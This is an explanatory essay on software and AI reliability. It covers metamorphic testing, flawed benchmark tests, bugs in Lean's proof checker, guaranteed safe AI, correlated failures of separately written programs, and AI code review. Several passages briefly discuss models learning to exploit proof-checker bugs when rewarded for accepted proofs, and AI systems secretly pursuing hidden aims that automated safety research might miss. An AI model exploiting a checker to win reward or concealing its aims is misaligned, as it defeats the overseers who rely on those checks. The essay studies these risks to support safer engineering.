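False alarms also make bugs harder to find, especially when real failures are rare. Suppose a model grades ten million answers and wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, raising about 10,000 false alarms. If the bug affects one request in ten million, someone has to find perhaps one real failure among them. Running more tests does not make this easier, because the number of false alarms grows with the number of tests.

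Metamorphic testing is a partial way around the problem. The tester only needs to know how the answers to two related inputs should compare, not the right answer to either one. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still use the fact that sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), by running a program on 1.2 and on π − 1.2 and comparing the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the program has a bug, though the tester still doesn't know which answer is wrong.

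This is useful for training code. Splitting a batch of text into pieces should not change the average loss, so comparing the loss with and without the split can expose the averaging bug in gradient accumulation. The same principle underlies the torchtest2 check that replaces one image and looks for changes in the answers about the others.

Testers can also apply the idea to finished models. A program that screens job applications should give the same verdict if only the applicant's name changes. A filter that blocks a dangerous request should still block it after someone adds a polite greeting. Each relation turns one test input into many, and a computer can check the results without a human judge.

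A wrong program can still satisfy a relation. A program that returned −sin(x) for every input would pass the sine test because both of its answers would be wrong in the same way. A filter that blocked nothing would also pass, since it would treat a request the same with or without the greeting. The choice of inputs matters too, since the faulty averaging code gives the right result whenever the pieces are equally long. Metamorphic testing detects inconsistency, so it finds a bug only if the tester has thought of a relation that the bug breaks and tried inputs that reveal it. Someone also has to be sure that the relation is true. That may be obvious for sines, but a polite greeting could legitimately change how a chatbot should reply.

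### Bugs in the tests

Tests are programs, or at least contain programs, so they have bugs too. AI benchmarks, the standard sets of problems companies use to compare their models, are a good place to see this because many people use them and have a reason to dispute the scores.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change solves the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which models had often failed to solve. The audit found that at least 59.4 percent of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a model could pass by remembering the solution.

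The audit found flawed tests in about 82 problems, which is at least 16 percent of the full 500 and a lot for a benchmark labelled "Verified". It does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty, because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that models kept failing, and a broken test is one reason a good model would keep failing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also had to correct FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The corrected version, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest part originally had 50 problems and now has 43. These problems were at the edge of what specialists can do, where a mistake in the answer key is easy to make and hard for anyone else to spot. This is another example of the oracle problem, and as models become better than most of the people who could check them, their developers will find it harder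 to tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

These audits concern tests of ability, where a mistake usually gives a model a lower score than it deserves. A mistake in a safety test can be more dangerous, because it can pass a system that should have failed. The chatbot filter with the outdated threshold passed such a test. Mistakes that make a model look worse than it is are also more likely to be found, because the company has a strong reason to investigate a low score. When a test wrongly passes an unsafe model, the company gets the result it hoped for, and an audit that starts from failed problems, as OpenAI's did, would mostly miss the faulty test.

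## What mathematical proof can and cannot show

A tester can try only some of the inputs that a program might receive. A formal proof, a machine-checked mathematical argument that a program meets its specification, covers every permitted input. It can therefore rule out a bug that would appear once in a trillion uses, which no realistic amount of testing could do. But it does not cover requirements that the specification leaves out, and it holds only if a lot of other software and hardware works correctly.

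### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers. The program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those it has already handled. The work goes like this:

1. The engineer writes the specification in a formal language. A first attempt might be that, for every list of numbers, the output is in ascending order.
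2. The engineer expresses the program in the same language, with exact rules for what each instruction does. If the program uses a disk or a network, the engineer also has to write down how that disk or network behaves.
3. The engineer writes the proof. An empty list is in order. If the numbers handled so far are in order, inserting the next one just before the first number that is at least as large (or at the end, if there is none) keeps them in order. So the output is in order, however long the list is.
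4. A proof checker goes through the argument and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The part that does this, the kernel, is small so that people can examine it closely. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how they found it.
5. Someone compiles the program and runs it.

The trusted base is everything a proof relies on without proving it. It includes the proof checker and usually the compiler, the operating system, the processor, and the engineer's description of the disk and the network. A mistake in any of these can make a proved program fail.

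### Proved and still wrong

The sorting program's specification is incomplete because it requires only that the output be in ascending order. An empty list counts as being in ascending order, so a program that throws away its input and returns an empty list would meet the specification. Nobody would write that program, but someone might easily write one that drops duplicates and turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. If the numbers were exam marks, one student's mark would be lost. The checker would still accept the proof, because the output is in ascending order.

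The engineer can fix this by adding that every number must occur in the output exactly as often as in the input. For plain numbers, the two requirements leave only one correct answer. But suppose a hospital uses the program to sort patients by urgency. The specification still lets it put equally urgent patients in any order, so someone who has waited four hours could end up behind someone who has just arrived. The specification also doesn't limit how long the program can take to finish.

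The details of the specification also matter for the chatbot filter whose scores changed from a 0–100 scale to a 0–1 scale. A specification that fixes the scale at 0 to 100 would expose the outdated threshold. If the specification only requires the filter to block every score above 80, the broken filter meets it and the error goes undetected. Many of the dangerous errors in the Voyager and Galileo software came from similar gaps in the specifications.

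### Attempts to break proved programs

Several teams have searched proved programs for bugs, which gives some idea of how much the proofs help in practice. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and compared how the translations behaved. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

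One of the 11 was CompCert, much of which its developers had proved correct. Csmith exposed six bugs in its unproved first stage that silently produced wrong code. In one case, the translated program concluded that −1 was greater than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two more bugs came from a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert produced values such as −44,432 that did not fit. The next program in the chain rejected them, so they did no harm. (A number too large for 16 bits is also what destroyed the first Ariane 5.)

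Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in those stages. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its latest development version was the only compiler they could not get to produce wrong code. By then CompCert's main developer had extended the proofs to some of the code where Csmith had found bugs. The result does not cover programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, because Csmith did not generate any.

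Compilers run in simpler conditions than distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must handle lost messages and crashes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems with proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Verdi's shim layer treated the result of a single network read as a complete request, so the server crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Chapar's shim layer did not handle duplicate messages, so a late copy of an old update could overwrite newer data.

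Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two of the 16 bugs were in the specifications. The parts that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, but found none in the three verified systems. Among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs, they found many in the protocols. In a mailing list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that this is the wrong comparison. The useful question is which technique gives the most reliable software for the same effort, and the study does not answer it. The three verified systems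 were also research prototypes, so their shim layers may have received less care than those of a commercial product.

In the most recent case, AI wrote both the program and the proof. Ten AI agents produced lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. (A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, but other proofs cover the individual steps of the compression format.)

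In April 2026, the author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed all the theorems and documentation from lean-zip, so that nothing would reveal that the code was proved, and set a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed in huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million runs they found two bugs:

- The program that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to contain several exabytes made it ask for more memory than the computer had, and it crashed. The agents had proved nothing about this part.
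- The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then had permission to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes of memory, which can let an attacker overwrite other data.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is impressive, but it can't be attributed to the proofs alone. The fuzzers mainly detect crashes and misuse of memory, and Lean's built-in rules prevent many such errors even in programs without theorems.

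The proved code held up in these cases partly by definition. If the checker works, proved code cannot violate its specification, so any remaining bug must lie in the specification, the unproved code or the trusted base. The empirical result is that determined people searched and found few bugs in total, in fairly predictable places. Littlewood and Strigini wanted figures for how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. These studies are the right sort of evidence, but they are too few and too different from each other to provide such a figure.

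### Bugs in the checker

A bug in the proof checker can be worse than one in a shim layer, because it may make every false statement provable. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a very short “proof” that Lean accepted. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and Anthropic's recent formal version was 13 million lines of Lean.

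Lean can establish the result of a calculation by working it out from the logical definitions, which is slow, or by compiling and running the calculation and accepting the output, which is what the command native_decide does. Trail of Bits found that the two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece starting extremely far past the end of the text, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Using both methods, Lean could "prove" that an empty text was equal to one that wasn't empty. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

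The fault was in the compiled code, not the kernel. The code did not match its logical definition, so only proofs that trusted the compiler were at risk. The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of version 4.34.0. Irving (2025) had reported an earlier bug of this kind in *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation*, where one method gave a number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and the other gave it as 1.

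An independent checker with strict settings would almost certainly have rejected the proof. Lean lists the axioms behind every theorem, which are the statements its proof assumes. Three axioms are standard, but the Fermat proof also used a fourth, which in effect assumed that the compiled calculation was right. Comparator, a tool for checking Lean proofs, permits only the three standard axioms in the example settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The sample output for LeanParanoia, another tool listed there, shows it rejecting a native_decide proof. Such tools would have caught the reliance on the compiler without detecting the fault in the text function. A user who permitted the extra axiom, for instance to save time on a long calculation, would have had no such protection.

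The kernel itself has had bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited the way the kernel handled a certain type of definition. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the underlying contradiction. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* describes a flaw in Lean versions before 4.32.2 that let hostile code produce a contradiction without any axioms, so inspecting the list of axioms would not have revealed it. The best defence against kernel bugs is probably a second kernel written by other people. Lean has several kernels, and its developers point out that disagreements between two kernels can expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

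AI has made it much easier to look for bugs in proof checkers, so these discoveries do not necessarily mean that the checkers are getting worse. Kumar had help from AI, and Trail of Bits found its bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. *Lean4Lean* notes, however, that nobody reported a bug of this sort in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its release history.

An engineer writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit one of these bugs by accident, so Lean's official guidance recommends different precautions for honest proofs and for proofs that may have been written to mislead. Proofs written by an AI system are hard to place in either category. Rewarding a model when the checker accepts its proofs can teach it to use any bug it comes across, even if nobody intends to cheat.

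### Proofs about neural networks

So far, the proofs have been about ordinary code. Mathematicians can also prove things about neural networks, the kind of model behind modern AI systems, because a neural network is a program that mostly does multiplication and addition. Many networks consist of units that multiply each input by a parameter, add up the results, and output zero if the total is negative.

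Suppose a tiny network receives a number x between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − 0.5 and another computes 0.5 − x, each with negative results replaced by zero, and the network outputs their sum. Someone wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. Each unit gives at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the two units can't both reach 0.5 for the same x. If x is below 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the second at most 0.5, and if x is 0.5 or more, the second gives zero and the first at most 0.5. The output is therefore at most 0.5, which proves the claim.

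Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer, but the number of cases can double with every unit, so thirty units can have about a billion combinations of "zero" and "not zero". Good tools avoid examining most of them, but exact proofs are still most practical for small networks, such as one that controls a machine using a handful of measurements. Loose bounds are quick to compute even for fairly large networks, but they often fail to prove anything useful. There is no known proof that a large language model has any broad safety property, such as never helping someone to build a weapon.

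Size is only one obstacle to proof. A property also has to be stated in terms of numbers before anyone can prove it, and no one has a formula for harmful advice, so no one can prove that a system will never give it. For a network that labels photographs, however, one could prove that making any pixels up to 1 percent brighter or darker will not change the label of a particular photograph. This covers far more altered images than anyone could test, but it applies only to images very close to that photograph, and it could be true even if the label was wrong from the start.

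Rounding can also undermine a proof about a network. Mathematicians usually reason with exact numbers, but processors round. In a common 32-bit format, for example, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. If a network adds 100 million to x and later subtracts it, the result in exact arithmetic is x. But if x is 0.7, the processor rounds the sum to 100 million, and the result is 0. A proof that the output equals x would be correct for exact arithmetic but wouldn't hold for the network as it actually runs.

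Ordinary networks rarely contain numbers that awkward, though someone who wanted to fool a verification tool could put them there. More often, rounding changes a result slightly, which matters when the result is close to a limit. The tool may also round, and report an upper bound of 0.5999 when the true one is 0.6001. It can avoid this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. Rounding in the network is harder to handle because it depends on the number format and the order in which the processors add numbers, and companies change both to make their models run faster. A proof can leave a margin for every possible order, but the margin grows as errors pass from one layer to the next, and may become too wide to prove anything.

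### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, not just about its code or its output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

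One attraction is that the guarantee does not depend on how the AI was built. If a silent bug in the training code spoiled a model, the verifier should still not certify the model's dangerous actions, even if nobody found the bug. But the three components are also programs, and mistakes in them would matter a great deal.

The proposal allows for very different levels of ambition. The least ambitious world model that might count is one a machine learned from data, which people then compare with known scientific models. More demanding versions would have experts audit the whole model, or prove that it follows from the laws of physics. Safety specifications range from a few limited rules written by hand to a complete account of everything people might want, which seems more like a theoretical limit than a plan.

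Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that engineers later reduced this to less than 0.4 percent per decade with the help of better theory. They also suggest a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that the AI is safe for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 percent over a thousand steps but 37 percent over a million. Someone also has to estimate ε. By the rule of three, showing from observation alone that it is below one in a million would take about three million steps without an error, so a proof does not avoid all the difficulty of testing.

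The best-known objections are in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The basic one is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool guaranteed that bugs would not make the program fail, but it did not guarantee a safe landing. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of Mars missions to software. Self-driving cars also use formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it won't crash.

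The other objections are mostly about the size of the task. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate only about 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the state of a body precisely enough to start the simulation. Someone who receives a machine with a safety proof also has no easy way to check that it is the machine the proof describes.

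*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a world model has to be right but doesn't have to be precise. A model that says a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Similarly, Ammann would check that a virus is safe by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would err on the safe side.

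Dickson also says that most advocates expect proofs of a zero failure rate. As Martinez Suñe points out in a comment, this is unfair to the proposal, which explicitly allows limits on the probability of harm.

It is harder to say whether anyone can build models that are cautious enough to be right and still precise enough to be useful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the biological proposals would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on Ammann's reply calls the idea that such models are feasible "risible". The same commenter says the plan to monitor a system while it runs would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring is how people would notice that the model was wrong.

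Ammann and Dickson agree about proving ordinary software correct, which is the part of the proposal most relevant to bugs, but they disagree about whether proofs can ever cover the rest of the world. Ammann recommends the approach for things like power grids and supply chains but does not think it suits chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Dickson thinks it is worth continuing to develop tools that prove code free of internal bugs, particularly since AI may soon run power plants and water treatment.

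### Cheaper proofs

Proofs have been rare mainly because they take so much work, and AI is quickly reducing that work. In a 2026 talk, Lean's developers describe a project to verify part of Move, a language for financial contracts. The proofs ran to 39,000 lines and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody did the work both ways to check. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but people still had to supply the new ideas. A Microsoft engineer working on a cryptographic library says in the same talk that his team is "verifying code faster than we can write it".

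Dickson accepted from the start that AI would help people write proofs. He argued that the hardest work is modelling the world and specifying what is safe, and that AI would not help enough with those tasks until it was already dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to help with them too, for example by finding cases where a specification gives a result its author didn't want. The recent successes do not show who is right, because nearly all of them are in software and mathematics, where it is relatively easy to state what has to be proved.

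As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is in reading specifications. Nobody will read 13 million lines of proof, which is fine if the checker works and someone has read the final theorem statement. With Comparator, a person writes the theorem in a separate file, and the tool confirms that the AI has proved that theorem and not an easier one with a similar name. According to Lean's documentation, this check is meaningful only if the person has written the theorem correctly.

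Two of the faults that Anthropic disclosed show that a proof's usefulness depends on its assumptions. The rule that scoring code must never receive a model's chain of thought is precise enough to specify. An attempt to prove that the code followed this rule would have exposed the error in Claude Mythos Preview's training, as long as it covered the code of every team that built training tasks. A proof that the machines in the cybersecurity tests could not reach the internet might not have helped, because it would have relied on someone's description of how those machines were connected, and Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about those connections.

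## Why a second program or reviewer may miss the same mistake

Ariane 5's standby guidance unit failed along with the active one because both ran the same program. Engineers sometimes try to avoid this by having separate teams each write their own version of a program, hoping the teams will make different mistakes. AI companies have a similar hope when they use one model to review another's code.

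### Several programs and a vote

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. All N programs then run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With three versions, a bug in one does no harm as long as the other two are right.

If three versions of a program each fail with probability p, and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same input with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or roughly 3p² when p is small. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, a majority would fail on about three in a million.

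A second version of a program would make a system much more reliable if the two versions failed independently. If each failed independently about once in 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Showing that a single version fails only once in 32,000 hours takes about 95,000 hours of testing, which ten computers could do in about a year. But Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. To check the assumption, a tester would have to wait for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system directly.

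When two versions of a program disagree, a vote cannot settle which is right, but the disagreement can serve as a warning. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two early examples. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways used two programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

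### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published their experiment in 1986 because engineers were already using separately written versions of a program in critical systems, but nobody had properly tested the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each version had to check radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor.

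The students worked separately. They had 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

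Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree.

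About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved versions from both universities, so shared teachers do not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests may be better at catching unusual mistakes, so that common misconceptions make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain. If so, careful testing would improve each version, but the remaining mistakes would be more alike across versions.

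### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, thought the experiment had tested a "casual programming process" and not the real method. He and his former students said that the problem was too small, that 200 tests were too few and that the experiment lacked strict rules to keep the programmers apart. In a later UCLA experiment with six versions, the programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair was identical.

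Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they followed the method as Avizienis had published it. The 200 tests came after the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also object to counting identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A vote depends on the programs' answers, so the relevant measure is how often they fail together. Their best evidence is a further experiment by a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's, and the failures were again not independent.

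Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same input, even if they gave different wrong answers. Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, argued that the system gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. This is true of an aircraft about to land, but less so of a railway, where stopping trains with a red signal is inconvenient but safe.

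Neither side's evidence shows that voting among separately written programs is useless. In the 1986 experiment, single versions failed on average about 700 times in a million inputs, while groups of three failed about 40 times, so voting made the system about 17 times more reliable. Based on the failure counts of the individual versions, groups of three would have failed only about once if the versions had failed independently, an improvement by a factor of more than 600.

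### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's paper, showed mathematically why programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. This can happen simply because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two of them work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². For any single input, then, the failures really are independent. But in use the input varies, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. By the definition of variance, this is

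E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the mean failure rate. Added to this is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each version independently fails on 10 percent of those, and that no version fails on the others. Each version therefore fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. When one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails too is 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

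If three versions failed independently, a majority of them would fail on about three inputs in a million. In this example, a majority fails on about 280 in a million, compared with 1,000 for a single version. On some inputs, voting can even make things worse. If 60 percent of programmers get a certain input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 65 percent of the time, and this rises towards 100 percent as more versions are added.

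The result is less discouraging if the teams work in different ways. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe an extension of the model by Littlewood and Miller, in which teams A and B use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. The chance of a joint failure is then

E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If A's programs fail only on inputs that B's programs always get right, the two never fail together, which is better than failing independently. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice, but even a small positive one is better than having two teams with the same weaknesses.

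### When AI writes the code and reviews it

AI makes extra versions and reviews of a program cheap, and it already writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Both companies sell coding tools and measured these shares themselves. The figures also don't show who made the important decisions.

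*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output. The firm measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. It came close to the target ten months later, when it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

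The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated tools were reviewing more pull requests than people were, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the number of changes doubles and the same share is faulty, the number of faulty changes doubles too. Developers also reverse only the mistakes they notice, so a flat reversal rate is weak evidence about how many silent bugs there are.

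The pattern may extend beyond companies to open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in these projects were closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

The mathematics of joint failures also applies to reviewers. A bug survives if the author makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, so what matters is whether the mistakes an AI tends to make are also the ones that an AI reviewer tends to miss. Suppose an AI has made 1,000 mistakes. A reviewer misses 5 percent of the 900 ordinary ones, but 80 percent of the other 100, which are of a kind that such models rarely notice. The table shows how many mistakes remain if every reviewer has the same weaknesses. (The numbers are invented.)

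| Number of reviewers | Mistakes left if all reviews were independent | Mistakes left with shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 16 | 66 |
| 3 | 2 | 51 |

After three reviews, almost all the remaining mistakes are of the difficult kind. A company that tested its reviewers by planting ordinary mistakes would find that each caught 95 percent, and might conclude that three reviewers would miss almost nothing. In one real case, several human and automated reviews missed the Claude Code bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning, although nobody has shown that they missed it for the same reason.

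### Do different models make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original anti-missile specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a model write and run code. Using 23 models and three programming languages gave 69 combinations. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million random inputs.

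At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 were pairs in which the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the failures came from a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For instance, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

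Ron and colleagues nevertheless call voting useful. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. But more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so voting helped much less with the mistakes that programs shared. About 32 percent of the groups still failed on some inputs, which is roughly the share expected if 18 of the 48 programs had the same bug and a group failed whenever it contained at least two of them.

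The specification has been public since 1986, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest.

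A single program was completely correct 88 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five programs was correct 91 percent of the time. That gain was 44 percent of what independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24 percent. Asking a model to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made little difference.

The programs' failures were even more closely related on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allowed. Testers are also more likely to leave these inputs out. Nogueira and colleagues then read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them relied on overall features of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how the values were arranged.

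The failures of more capable models tended to overlap less with those of other models. But the best mixed pair was slightly less reliable than the best model alone, so adding a weaker model for variety can reduce reliability. The study also left out the largest models of the time, and contest problems are much smaller and clearer than most real software.

Both experiments tested models on writing code, not reviewing it. A model that confuses the two circles when it writes a program will probably accept the same confusion in another program. But a reviewer can test the program on a few awkward triangles, and finding one counterexample may be easier than writing a correct program. The experiments make it unsafe to assume that an AI author and an AI reviewer fail independently, but they do not show how many bugs AI reviewers miss.

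### Errors in automated safety research

Some AI companies also hope to use AI for alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that this could lead a company to release a dangerous model by mistake, even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone.

It imagines a series of AI systems, each of which helps to study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly pursuing an aim of its own. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys that system and uses it to help assess its successor. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

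1. Researchers cannot measure directly whether a very capable system is safe, because they cannot let it loose where it could do serious harm and watch. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results mean.
2. People are often wrong about such judgements, and an AI trained on people's approval learns to make the same errors.
3. The assessment combines many results that may share a hidden flaw. If researchers treat them as independent, they will be too confident.
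4. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. Here, the company may find out only after it has deployed a dangerous system.

A shared flaw can undermine a large body of evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous aim. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 percent chance that all ten used the same faulty evaluation software, and that the fault would hide the aim, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 percent, and running more studies with the same software would not lower it below that. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

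Human research has such flaws too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why they could be harder to find in research done by AI. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may miss the same mistakes. They can produce more work than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

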